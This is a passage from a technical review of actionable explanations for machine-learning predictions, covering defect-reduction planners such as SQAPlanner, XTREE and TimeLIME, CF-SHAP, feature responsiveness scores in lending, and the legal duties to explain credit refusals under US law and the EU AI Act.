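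Tantithamthavorn and colleagues applied the rule method to their file with a 70% risk score. The rules added thresholds to LIME's three top factors: fewer than 29 declaration lines, fewer than two developers, and an ownership share above 0.85. They also included warnings against lowering the ratio of comments to code or letting more minor developers work on the file.

Rajapaksha and colleagues tested SQAPlanner on 32 releases of nine Java projects, against two other rule-based explainers called Anchor and LORE. They used three standard measures of a rule:

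- *Coverage* is the share of files that meet the condition. SQAPlanner's median was 89%.
- *Confidence* is the share of those files for which the conclusion holds. The median was 99%.
- *Lift* is the confidence divided by the share of all files for which the conclusion holds. The median was 6.6.

SQAPlanner did best on all three. However, the figures for coverage and lift can't describe the same rule, because lift as defined here is never more than 1 divided by coverage. A rule that covers 89% of files has a lift of at most 1.12, and a rule with a lift of 6.6 covers at most 15% of files. A team therefore shouldn't expect a single rule to be both widely applicable and highly informative.

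The rules were at least stable. When Rajapaksha and colleagues generated them again for the same file, the two sets had a median overlap of 0.92, where 1 means identical. They also report that, for 55% to 87% of the defective files, SQAPlanner produced guidance that applied to the next release. (Their survey of practitioners comes up later, under testing.)

Even a rule with 99% confidence may fail for the file in question. Files with fewer than 100 lines usually also have fewer methods and fewer links to other classes, and the model may classify them as clean for those reasons. A developer who only shortens the 200-line file may still get a prediction of "defective". Querying the model once with the shortened file would show whether the prediction changes. Even if it does, the file may not have fewer bugs. Rajapaksha and colleagues caution that their rules describe associations, not causes.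 *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* (2024) describes a more recent planner, CounterACT, which mines rules about changes and presents the resulting plans as counterfactual explanations.

### CF-SHAP

Counterfactual SHAP (CF-SHAP) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the group an applicant is compared with. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue that a refused applicant has little use for a comparison with all applicants, or even with all successful ones. For example, someone with a new account and no mortgage learns more from being compared with accepted customers in a similar position than with long-standing customers who own homes.

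CF-SHAP therefore chooses a separate background dataset for each person:

1. Find counterfactuals for the person. Albini and colleagues simply took the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model accepts.
2. Compute SHAP scores with these people as the background dataset.
3. For each feature, compare the person's value with the counterfactuals' average. The sign of the difference is the *derived trend*:

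$$\tau_i = \text{sgn}\bigl(E[x'_i] - x_i\bigr)$$

A trend of +1 means "increase this feature" and −1 means "decrease it". The scores determine which features to change, and the trends give the direction of change, which ordinary SHAP scores lack. The scores and trends both depend on the accepted neighbours.

For example, in the earlier lender's model (half of income minus debts), the refused applicant earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. Compared with the average applicant, the scores were −5 for income and −2 for debts, although paying off debts was the more effective change. If the comparison is instead with the nearest accepted applicants, and they earn £32,000 and owe £10,000 on average, the scores become −1 for income and −2 for debts. Debts then come first, and the trends are to raise income and reduce debts.

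But the improvement depends on the neighbours. If they earned £36,000 and owed £11,000, the scores would be −3 and −1, and income would be first again. The trends can also mislead when accepted cases lie on both sides of the person. Suppose that acceptance requires a value of at least 1 on the *x*² curve discussed above. For someone at 0.1, the accepted points near −1 and near 1 could average 0. The trend would then be to decrease *x*, although the person could reach the nearest accepted point by increasing it.

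To test CF-SHAP, Albini and colleagues needed a way to measure how useful a set of scores is to someone who wants a different decision. Their measure, *counterfactual-ability*, is the negative of the lowest cost at which a person who follows the explanation can obtain the desired prediction:

$$\text{CF}(x,\varphi,\tau) = -\min_{\substack{x' \in A(x,\varphi,\tau)\\ F(x') \neq F(x)}} c(x, x')$$

*F* is the model's decision, *c* is the cost of moving from *x* to *x*′, and *A* is the set of changes that a person with this explanation might try. The answer depends heavily on *A*, so the assumptions about people's behaviour matter:

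- They change only the *k* features with the highest scores among those that count towards refusal.
- They move each feature in the direction of its trend.
- They divide their effort between the features in fixed proportions, which are either random or proportional to the scores. In effect, they walk along a straight line until the model accepts them.
- The cost of a change is the number of percentiles it covers. A person who moves from the 40th to the 55th percentile of income has used up 0.15.

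If the line never reaches an acceptable point, the counterfactual-ability is minus infinity.

Albini and colleagues trained tree-based models on two credit datasets and one on wine quality, and took up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions from each. They compared CF-SHAP with ordinary SHAP against three fixed backgrounds: the whole training set, the training cases with the desired label, and those with the desired prediction. They scored each comparison as the share of cases in which CF-SHAP led to a route requiring less effort, minus the share in which it led to one requiring more. CF-SHAP had the advantage on all three datasets, and its advantage tended to grow with the number of features that people could change. The advantage also held for both ways of dividing the effort and for two ways of totalling it.

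The comparison has two weaknesses. It counts how often CF-SHAP required smaller changes but not how much smaller they were, so many of its wins could be slight. Also, ordinary SHAP does not indicate which way to change a feature, so Albini and colleagues gave it the same directions for everybody, based on each feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data, while CF-SHAP had directions for each individual. CF-SHAP's advantage may therefore come partly or even mostly from these directions, which do not involve Shapley's formula.

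### Searching for a counterfactual directly

If *A* contains every possible change instead of a single line, the same calculation becomes an ordinary search for a counterfactual:

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') = \text{desired prediction}, \quad x' \in P$$

Here *P* is the set of plausible inputs. Researchers disagree about what makes an input plausible. Albini and colleagues list definitions that require few changes, similarity to real data, consistency with causal relationships, or changes that a person can make.

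The output is a full set of target values, which specifies the features to change, the directions and the sizes. No attribution scores are needed. Querying the model shows whether a point is acceptable, but choosing between acceptable points requires a cost function, which somebody has to supply. In the lender's model, the refused applicant can succeed by paying off £2,000 of debt or by earning £4,000 more. If every pound counts equally, paying off debt has the lower cost. If paying off a pound is three times as hard as earning one, the costs are 6 and 4, so the recommendation changes to earning more even though the model is the same.

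Some models make the minimisation harder than others. If a model's output varies smoothly, an algorithm can follow the slope towards acceptance. The output of models built from decision trees changes in steps and has no useful slope, so programmers use other search methods, including genetic algorithms, or search the training data, as Albini and colleagues did. Searching the training data is crude, but it guarantees that every counterfactual is a combination of values that some real person had.

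Under the same cost function and without extra plausibility requirements, a direct search that finds the lowest-cost counterfactual does at least as well as CF-SHAP on counterfactual-ability, because the search covers every point on CF-SHAP's line. Albini and colleagues prefer scores for other reasons. A single counterfactual leaves people no room to choose changes that suit them better, and a long list of counterfactuals is hard to take in. US credit regulations also require lenders to state the key factors behind a refusal, which fits a short ranking of features. These are good reasons to give applicants scores and trends, but they don't justify withholding the counterfactuals, which CF-SHAP has to find anyway.

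### XTREE and older planners

Planning from code metrics is older than LIME. Krishna and Menzies describe three planners that other researchers proposed between 2010 and 2014, all of which set limits for a whole project. One, by Alves and colleagues, lowers any metric that exceeds the value below which 70% of the code falls, with longer classes counting for more. Oliveira and colleagues proposed limits that a certain share of the code has to respect, such as a complexity of at most 14 for 85% of methods. Shatnawi's planner fits a logistic regression to one metric at a time and finds the value at which the probability of a defect reaches 5%:

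$$\text{limit} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} - \alpha\right)$$

With a slope β of 0.1 and an intercept α of −4, the limit is about 10.6. With an intercept of −2, it is about −9.4, because even a class with a value of zero has a 12% chance of being buggy. Counts can't be negative, so no class could meet this limit. This could easily happen in the data that Krishna and Menzies used, where five of the ten projects have bugs in over half of their classes.

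XTREE produces a plan for an individual class, and it does so without a black-box model or an explainer. It groups the values of each metric into ranges and builds a decision tree, which splits the classes again and again by whichever metric best separates buggy from clean. For a class that needs a plan, XTREE then takes three steps:

1. Find the branch that the class falls into.
2. Find a nearby branch with a lower share of defects.
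3. Return the differences between the two branches as the plan.

*Don't Tell Me What Is, Tell Me What Ought To Be!* (Krishna, 2017) gives an example. Classes on the current branch have an LCOM (the number of method pairs that share no variable) of 2,541 to 4,576, are coupled to 27 to 157 other classes, and have a defect probability of 1. A neighbouring branch has a defect probability of 0, with LCOM between 301 and 2,541 and CAM, a measure of how similar the methods' parameters are, between 0.12 and 0.19. The plan is to bring LCOM and CAM into those ranges. It leaves out coupling because the better branch doesn't depend on it.

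So XTREE takes its features, directions and targets from groups of real classes that had fewer bugs. This avoids the arbitrary targets of the LIME planner, but the groups may be small. In Krishna's tree, classes in the branch next to the current one are coupled to more classes (between 157 and 202) but have only half the defect probability. More coupling is unlikely to prevent bugs. A more likely explanation is that each of these branches contains only a few classes, so the absence of bugs in the better branch may also be partly luck.

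Krishna and Menzies offer a variant called BELLTREE for projects without enough data of their own. It builds the tree from another project in the same community, chosen because models trained on that project predict well for the other projects there.

When developers ask how to carry out a plan, Krishna and Menzies also want to show them an example from the developers' own project. XTREE therefore looks for metrics that usually change together and rejects any plan that doesn't match known earlier changes. However, the procedure they illustrate records each file's metric values and finds common combinations, such as low RFC, few lines and low coupling in three of five files. This shows that files like these exist, but not that a developer ever turned a different kind of file into one of them. TimeLIME's comparison of two releases is closer to a record of what developers have changed.

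## Actionability: whether the recommended change can be made

A plan is actionable if the person who receives it can do something that brings every feature it covers to its target. Researchers use the word for three different conditions:

- *Permitted*: the change is consistent with what the feature measures. Nobody's age can fall, and no class can have half a method.
- *Possible*: this person can make the change with the time, money and skills they have.
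- *Precedented*: someone has made such a change before.

An applicant who cares full-time for a relative may be unable to double their income, even though that change is permitted and has many precedents. Conversely, a software team can often make a change that nobody on the project has tried. A description of the features is enough to determine which changes are permitted. Finding precedents requires records of past changes, and often only the person concerned knows what is possible.

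### Constraints on features

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, express the permitted changes as constraints that software can check. These are their examples for lending:

| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Immutable | Age cannot change |
| One-directional | A record of a recent payment can appear but not disappear |
| Whole-number | The number of late payments is a whole number up to 12 |
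| One of several | Housing is exactly one of "own", "rent" and "other" |
| Logically linked | Without a savings account, the savings balance is zero |
| Causally linked | If the account history gets longer, the applicant gets older |

Age appears twice because no plan can recommend changing it, but it still changes when someone waits five years to build up an account history. Cheon and colleagues therefore write a person's new features as

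$$x' = x + v + z(v)$$

where *v* is the change the person makes to one feature and *z*(*v*) is the effect of that change on the others. (How to estimate such side effects is a topic for the section on observational data.)

The *reachable set* of feature *j*, written *Rⱼ*(*x*), contains every point that a person at *x* can reach through permitted changes to that feature, side effects included. The *responsiveness score* is the share of those points that receive the desired prediction:

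$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\left|\{x' \in R_j(x) : f(x') = \text{desired prediction}\}\right|}{|R_j(x)|}$$

If the reachable set is empty, the score is 0. For example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant can pay off loans or find a guarantor:

| Change | New features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off one loan | 2 loans, no guarantor | approve |
| Pay off two loans | 1 loan, no guarantor | refuse |
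| Pay off all three loans | 0 loans, no guarantor | approve |
| Find a guarantor | 3 loans, guarantor | approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans work, so that feature scores 2/3. The guarantor scores 1 and age scores 0. Unlike SHAP scores, these scores measure what happens when the applicant changes a feature.

The score is the probability that a permitted change picked at random would succeed, but people don't pick at random. This applicant would probably start by paying off one loan, which would be enough. Adding a guarantor has the higher score but may be much harder. Readers also can't tell from a score of 2/3 that paying off one loan succeeds but paying off two fails.

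Constraints do not depend on the model, so a lender can compute the reachable sets once and use them to compare many models. If the features have only a few possible values, the software lists every reachable point; otherwise it draws a sample. In one experiment, Cheon and colleagues drew 500 points per feature. With a sample that size, if at least 1% of the permitted values work, the chance of missing every one that works is below 1%. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) extends sampling to changes whose side effects are uncertain.

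The choice of range matters when values are sampled from it. Cheon and colleagues list a permitted range for monthly income of 0 to about 3 million. When values are drawn evenly from that range, nearly all are incomes an ordinary applicant will never have, so a high score might only mean that the model approves the very rich.

### Predictions that no permitted change can alter

A prediction is fixed if it is unfavourable at every point the person can reach. This doesn't require a badly trained model, as Cheon and colleagues show with an invented dataset of 160 borrowers:

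| Aged 60 or over | Savings of at least 60,000 | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 40 | 10 | refuse |
| no | yes | 10 | 30 | approve |
| yes | no | 20 | 10 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 30 | 10 | refuse |

In each row, the model predicts the more common outcome. A younger applicant can get approved by saving more, but the model refuses older applicants whether or not they have savings. Of the 70 older borrowers, 20 repaid their loans, but this model would have refused them whatever they did.

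SHAP doesn't show this. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and all 160 borrowers are the background data. The average prediction is 0.25, and the prediction for an older applicant without savings is 0. Knowing either the applicant's age or their lack of savings lowers the expected prediction to 0, so Shapley's formula divides the difference equally and gives each feature −0.125. If the lender then removes age from the explanation because nobody can change it, savings is the only reason left, and the applicant would naturally conclude that saving more will help.

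Checking the applicants in a dataset one at a time can miss such groups, because future applicants may be unlike anyone in the dataset. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) proposes searching whole regions of the feature space instead, such as the region containing all plausible applicants. In the example, the search should find the region "aged 60 or over", so a lender could discover the problem before using the model.

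### How common the problem is in lending data

Cheon and colleagues measured this on three public credit datasets. They turned most of the features into yes-or-no questions, such as whether monthly income is at least 5,000, so they could list every point a person could reach. They trained three types of model on each dataset and examined everyone the models refused.

The HELOC dataset contains applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's home. After cleaning, 5,842 applications remained, and each model refused between 56% and 58% of them. The refused applicants divide as follows:

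| Model | AUC on test data | Fixed prediction | One feature is enough | Two or more features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| Random forest | 0.790 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.785 | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. The three models have almost equal AUCs, but XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gives fixed predictions to more than twice the share of refused applicants that logistic regression does. A lender could avoid many fixed predictions here just by choosing a different model. On the other two datasets, the share of fixed predictions ranged from 0.2% to 28.6%.

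These percentages depend on the constraints, some of which are disputable, although Cheon and colleagues describe them as indisputable. In one dataset they treat the size and duration of the loan as immutable, but an applicant can often ask for a smaller loan. In the HELOC data, they also treat an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk as immutable, but it would probably improve if the applicant paid off debts. Such constraints make fixed predictions look more common than they are. But real applicants also face personal obstacles that the constraints leave out, so the true share with no workable way to change the prediction could be higher or lower than 22.2%.

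### Why removing immutable features is not enough

US lenders commonly explain a refusal by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues generated such lists, with four features each, and checked whether the applicant could get approved by changing just one of the listed features. For logistic regression on the HELOC data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such feature.

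Replacing immutable features in the list with the next-highest ones helped only a little. The share of SHAP lists with no responsive features fell to 70.3%, and all four features were responsive in only 0.2% of the lists.

The 0.2% figure makes SHAP look worse than it is, because few applicants could have received four good suggestions from any method. Most refused applicants had no responsive feature at all, and the lists based on responsiveness scores, which include only features that work, averaged 2.3 entries. SHAP's results for the 41.0% of applicants for whom one feature was enough are more informative. Filtered SHAP showed at least one responsive feature to 29.7% of all refused applicants, or almost three quarters of that group. Without the filter, it did so for 55% of the group.

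So most of the remaining failures are lists that SHAP produced for people who could not have gained approval by changing any single feature. Some of these people could have gained it by changing several of the listed features together, but the study still counts their lists as failures. For the 22.2% whose predictions are fixed, every list is misleading if the applicant reads it as advice.

Filtering also keeps or removes each feature for everyone, but responsiveness varies from person to person. For one refused applicant in another dataset, SHAP's top four features were a history of late payments, the share of available credit in use, age and the number of dependants. Only the share of credit in use would pass the filter, because the other three are immutable, but no change to it would have got this person approved. Either a higher income or more than one credit line would have worked, but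 neither feature was in SHAP's top four.

A recommendation to change a responsive feature also has to specify the direction and the amount. Cheon and colleagues repeated part of the study with an XGBoost model and the original numerical values. One applicant who was using 99% of their available credit could get approved by reducing this to 66%, but not to 55%. Below about 50%, the model would approve them again. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would lead to approval was a decrease of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one responsive feature for which every change beyond some threshold led to approval, in the direction most people would expect.

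Advising anyone to earn less would be absurd, even though a lower income would raise the model's output. It is better to change the model, for example by training it so that its output never falls as income rises. Where that isn't practical, the explanation should at least state the thresholds.

### What the law requires

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must notify refused applicants of the specific, principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) says these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that the notices should help people improve their credit status, but the reasons don't have to be things the applicant can change.

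In May 2025 the bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). The duty remained, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. An amended Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists changes concerning discrimination and special credit programmes, but none concerning the notices.

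Cheon and colleagues propose replacing SHAP with responsiveness scores, but the accuracy requirement makes this hard. If a lender refused someone mainly because of late payments, a notice that mentions only income would be useful but inaccurate. Cheon and colleagues also suggest withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions and alerting the developers or regulators instead, but US lenders owe those people reasons too. A notice could give the actual reasons for the refusal and state separately which changes, if any, would alter the decision.

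Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who considers such a decision harmful can demand an explanation if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". It doesn't have to say what would change the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU guidelines that would make the explanations actionable.

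It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right. An amendment to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main rules for such systems, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. The right may therefore already exist, or it may have no effect until the rules that define these systems as high-risk apply.

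### Precedent as a test of practicality

In software, constraints on the metrics rule out few changes because nearly every metric can rise or fall, but a busy team may not manage to make the change. In TimeLIME, Peng and Menzies therefore assume that a change is plausible if it has occurred before.

Limiting recommendations to changes a team has made before excludes good new ones. If a team has never split up its largest classes, TimeLIME will not recommend doing so, even if the project needs it. Because the planner compares only two releases, it also misses changes the team made earlier and those that similar projects make routinely.

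Peng and Menzies reply that they aim for achievable plans, not optimal ones. They argue that nobody can tell whether a plan is optimal, and that if a team has been reducing bugs at a satisfactory rate, TimeLIME will help it continue. This is a fair defence of using precedent to choose between plans, but it isn't safe to assume that a team's progress has been satisfactory. In Log4j, one of the projects they studied, bugs in the files they tracked rose from 83 to 120 between two releases.

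The reply also gives no reason for a planner to reject unprecedented changes outright. The planner could show them separately, with a warning that nobody on the project has tried them. A developer can judge whether a new kind of change is practical, but only if the planner shows it.

A precedent may also not apply to the class in question. Reducing coupling has precedents and the metric permits it, but this is hardly possible for Camel's Exchange.java, whose coupling probably comes from the classes that depend on it.

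### From metrics to refactorings

Developers usually change metrics by refactoring, which means restructuring the code without changing what it does. To find out how refactorings affect the metrics, Peng and Menzies applied each of 16 types ten times to randomly chosen parts of their code and measured all twenty metrics before and after. Here are five of the refactorings and four of the metrics:

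| Refactoring | Lines of code | Coupled classes (CBO) | Methods plus methods called (RFC) | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move part of a class into a new class | falls | rises | falls | falls |
| Merge a class into another | rises | falls | rises | rises |
| Move a method to another class | falls | no effect | no effect | sometimes rises |
| Merge a method into the code that calls it | sometimes falls | no effect | falls | rises |
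| Hide one class behind another, so that callers deal with only one | no effect | falls | no effect | no effect |

Suppose a plan is to reduce both lines of code and coupling, as in TimeLIME's plan for the invented class in the previous section. No single refactoring among the 16 does both. Splitting the class is the natural way to shorten it, but that raises coupling. The developer could instead move some methods elsewhere and hide a class behind another. The table doesn't show whether this would be enough to reach the targets, because it gives the direction of each change but not its size.

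Peng and Menzies matched TimeLIME's most frequent plans for each project with refactorings from the table. In nine of eleven cases, the plan needed fewer refactorings than it had metric changes, which they take as a sign that developers could carry out the plans. Xalan's two common plans contradict each other, and the matched refactorings mainly merge classes for one plan and split them for the other.

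But some of the matches are incomplete. The plan for Apache POI includes making less of the data private, and none of the 16 refactorings does that. A developer could easily do it by making private fields public, but programmers generally regard that as bad practice. One plan for Camel changes four metrics, and the two refactorings listed for it affect only two of them, and not in every trial. So the matching shows that developers could carry out parts of many plans, but not that they could carry out each plan in full.

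### Recommending actions instead of feature values

Another approach is to start from things people can do and work out which features they change. Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025), in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, distinguish three kinds of recommendation that do this:

- Actions that add known amounts to several features or subtract them. Eating a portion of tuna changes a person's intake of protein, sodium and many other nutrients at once.
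- Actions that bring several features up to a required threshold. For example, collecting a prescription might deal with both blood pressure and cholesterol in a health check.
- A single overarching action that covers everything necessary, such as completing a training programme to qualify for a job.

They tested the first kind on health survey data from 9,120 people. A linear model used nutrient intake and a few demographic features to predict whether a person had a healthy waist-to-hip ratio. The available actions were 3,901 foods, each with a known nutrient content and a cost in either money or calories. For each person with an unhealthy prediction, an algorithm searched for the cheapest set of foods to add or remove that would change the prediction. It solved

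$$\min_{a,\,s} \sum_j \text{cost}_j\, a_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^{\top}\Bigl(x + \sum_j a_j s_j v_j\Bigr) + b > 0$$

Here *aⱼ* is 1 if the recommendation includes food *j* and 0 otherwise, *sⱼ* is +1 for adding the food and −1 for removing it, and *vⱼ* lists its nutrients. The model has weights *c* and a constant *b*, and it predicts "healthy" when its output is above zero.

These recommendations contained about 2 foods on average and changed about 16 features. Ordinary counterfactuals for the same people changed about 9 features, which Naggita and colleagues count as 9 actions. That count is somewhat artificial, because nobody can change their iron intake without changing what they eat, and one food might change several of the nine features. But this also supports their main point, because people given a list of nutrient targets have to work out for themselves which foods would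 meet it. Each set of foods was the best choice for 27.5 people on average, while every ordinary counterfactual was unique to one person.

*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. It measures this with seven questions, including whether the reader can identify at least one feasible action and break it down into steps. In the study, 165 online workers rated explanations of loan decisions and of predictions about which employees would resign. They rated explanations that recommended specific actions as more actionable than counterfactuals or typical examples. The cases were hypothetical, so the ratings show how practical the advice seemed, not whether anyone could follow it.

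Naggita and colleagues' method also needs a list of actions with known effects on every feature. Food databases provide such a list for nutrients, but the researchers had to generate 100 artificial actions for their experiment with threshold actions. A lender would need to know how consolidating debts, for example, changes each item in a credit file. A software team would need to know the size of each refactoring's effect on its own code, and ten trials per refactoring, recorded only as rises and falls, are not enough to estimate it.

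## Succinctness: how few changes a plan should ask for

The succinctness of a plan is the number of features it changes, and fewer is better. Researchers who work on counterfactuals usually call this sparsity. *FCx* (2026), which presents an algorithm for generating counterfactuals, defines it as

$$S(x, x') = \sum_{p=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}(x_p \neq x'_p)$$

where the indicator is 1 if feature *p* changes and 0 if it doesn't. The count can differ from the length of the list that people see. In the earlier example, the plain LIME planner gave RFC a target that the class already met, which makes the list longer without adding a change.

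*Implementing Effective Changes in Software Projects to Optimize Runtimes and Minimize Defects* uses succinctness only to choose between equally effective plans, on the grounds that shorter plans are easier to explain and faster to implement. It is plausible that shorter plans are easier to explain, but they are often no faster to implement.

### Fewer changes can take more effort

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes the number of features changed from how much they change. Neither is the same as effort. For example, the refused applicant in the earlier lender's model (half of income minus debts, in thousands of pounds) needs 2 more points. Suppose that effort grows with the square of the amount, because each extra pound is harder to find than the last, and that paying off £1,000 of debt is as hard as earning £2,000 more. The effort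 of earning *i* thousand pounds more and paying off *d* thousand pounds of debt is then *i*² + (2*d*)².

| Plan | Features changed | Total change | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £4,000 more | 1 | £4,000 | 16 |
| Pay off £2,000 | 1 | £2,000 | 16 |
| Earn £2,000 more and pay off £1,000 | 2 | £3,000 | 8 |

The plan with two changes takes half the effort of either plan with one change. If each extra pound took the same effort as the one before it, with total effort equal to *i* + 2*d*, all three plans would take the same effort and the applicant might as well choose a single change.

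Allowing more changes can never raise the lowest possible effort, because every shorter plan is still available, but each additional change reduces it by less. If the applicant had more features as useful as these two, spreading the change evenly over *k* of them would take an effort of 16/*k*. The second change would reduce the effort by 8 points, and the fifth by only 0.8. If each change also added 2 points of inconvenience whatever its size, the totals for one to four changes would be 18, 12, 11.3 and 12, so three changes would be best. This is a good reason to keep plans short, but the number of changes is only one part of the total and can't replace it.

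In real data, too, a plan with few changes can include a very large one. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports counterfactuals for flights under four set-ups. The median number of changed features was three in one set-up and five in the others. In all four, departure delay had the largest changes, and it also changed frequently.

### How long the plans for reducing bugs are

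Peng and Menzies compared plan sizes on eight Java projects, one of which they used twice. They also gave each planner an improvement score (examined in the section on judging plans). A plan gets credit for bugs that disappeared from a file, in proportion to how closely the plan matches the file's later metrics. In *Less is More*, Krishna, Menzies and Layman (2016) had earlier measured XTREE's plans on five projects.

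| Planner | Metrics changed, out of 20 | Median improvement score | Recommended changes that developers later made |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLIME | fewer than 5 on average | 84% | 74% |
| Plain LIME | far more than TimeLIME | 60% | 69% |
| XTREE | 1 to 4, according to Krishna and colleagues | 52% | 36% |
| Oliveira | not consistently fewer than TimeLIME | 50% | 7% |
| Alves | not consistently fewer than TimeLIME | 47% | 8% |
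| Shatnawi | consistently fewer than TimeLIME | 18% | 0.3% |

Shatnawi's plans were the shortest and had the lowest improvement score in all nine trials, though in one of them they tied with a planner that makes random recommendations. The random planner's median was 38%. Developers made almost none of the changes that Shatnawi's method recommended, so these results don't show that brevity harms a plan. They illustrate why succinctness is useful only for comparing plans that work, since a plan that recommended no changes would be the shortest.

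The ranking of planners by plan length is also unsettled. Krishna and colleagues compared XTREE with Shatnawi's method, Alves's method and a planner based on clustering, and found that XTREE changed the fewest metrics. Three of their five projects also appear in the comparison by Peng and Menzies, so the choice of projects is unlikely to explain the whole difference in rankings. The two studies may have implemented the planners differently, and XTREE had changed between them.

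The difference in length between plain LIME's plans and TimeLIME's may also be smaller than it sounds. Peng and Menzies write that plain LIME proposes changes to "dozens of attributes", but their data have only twenty. Much longer plans should include more of the changes that developers later made, or more changes that they never made. But plain LIME's plans included 61% of the later changes and TimeLIME's 59%, and the two methods were also close in the share of their recommended changes that developers made. These figures are hard to reconcile with a large difference in length, unless they describe different sets of plans.

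TimeLIME's plans are short partly because of its limit of five metrics. Peng and Menzies call five a useful default and leave the comparison with other limits to future work. *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* later compared limits for its own planner, CounterACT, and chose ten, which gave the closest match with developers' later changes and stable results for precision and recall combined. This suggests that a limit of five can exclude useful metrics before the search for a plan begins. It isn't evidence for long plans, because a plan can contain fewer changes than the limit allows.

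### Changes that work only together

Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who both earns at least £35,000 and owes at most £10,000. The applicant with £30,000 of income and £12,000 of debts has no guarantor. Neither raising income alone nor paying off debts alone will get the loan, so both features have a responsiveness score of zero. Someone who tests one feature at a time would conclude that only a guarantor can help. Over a third of the HELOC applicants whom logistic regression refused needed to change two or more features.

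The example also shows the difference between two meanings of "minimal", which *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) attributes to different methods. Some methods look for a set of features from which nothing can be dropped, so both the guarantor alone and the pair of income and debts qualify. Others look for the smallest number of features and would return only the guarantor. A planner that reports only the shortest plan would therefore leave out the one needed by an applicant who can't find a guarantor.

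Finding pairs of changes takes more queries than finding single changes, but not many more. Twenty metrics form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, although the planner also has to try several values for each metric. Groups of five are harder to search because there are 15,504 of them.

How a plan is presented also matters, because people may assume they can pick the easiest item from a list. XTREE's plans, for example, combine conditions that developers have to meet at the same time, so a developer who carries out half of a plan may see no change in the prediction.

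### One edit, many metrics

In software, the number of metrics a plan changes is a poor measure of how many kinds of edit developers must make. Krishna and Menzies used earlier studies to tabulate how 12 code edits, mostly refactorings, affect nine metrics. Extracting a method, which moves part of a long method into a new one, raises five of them: lines of code, number of methods, WMC, RFC and LCOM. A plan to raise exactly those five metrics therefore lists five changes but takes only one type of edit.

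Of the 12 edits in the table, two affect none of the nine metrics, three affect only lines of code, and the other seven each affect between four and seven metrics. So no single edit in the table can carry out a plan that changes two metrics and leaves the other seven alone. The developer has to combine edits whose side effects cancel, or accept changes that the plan doesn't mention.

The planner calculated the benefit of changing two metrics with the others held constant. If an edit also changes five others, the model's prediction for the new file may be quite different from the one the planner used.

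Krishna and colleagues make a related criticism of planners that set a limit for each metric. Such planners treat code as bad if any metric exceeds its limit:

$$\text{bad} = (a_1 > t_1) \lor (a_2 > t_2) \lor \dots$$

It follows logically that code is better when every metric is within its limit:

$$\text{better} = (a_1 \le t_1) \land (a_2 \le t_2) \land \dots$$

Krishna and colleagues call this the "conjunctive fallacy". The logic is valid, but it ignores trade-offs between metrics, such as the rise in coupling when a developer splits a large class. XTREE usually recommended fewer lines of code but often recommended raising other metrics. A good short plan may therefore have to include a change that seems to make the code worse.

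### A short reason is not a short plan

Some explainers instead look for a minimal reason. This is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. FoX, an explainer for models that predict whether a code change will introduce bugs, uses formal reasoning to produce explanations that are provably correct and minimal.

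A minimal reason explains why the prediction holds, which is different from the smallest change that would alter it. Suppose a code change has three warning signs: it adds many lines, it touches many files, and its author is new to the project. Here are two possible models:

| The model predicts "risky" if the change has | Minimal reason | Smallest plan |
|---|---|---|
| at least one warning sign | any one sign | remove all three |
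| all three warning signs | all three signs | remove any one |

Under the first model, a developer might read "it adds many lines", shorten the change and get the same prediction, because either of the other signs is enough to produce it. In general, a plan has to alter at least one feature from every minimal reason to change the prediction, and a single short reason doesn't show how many others there are.

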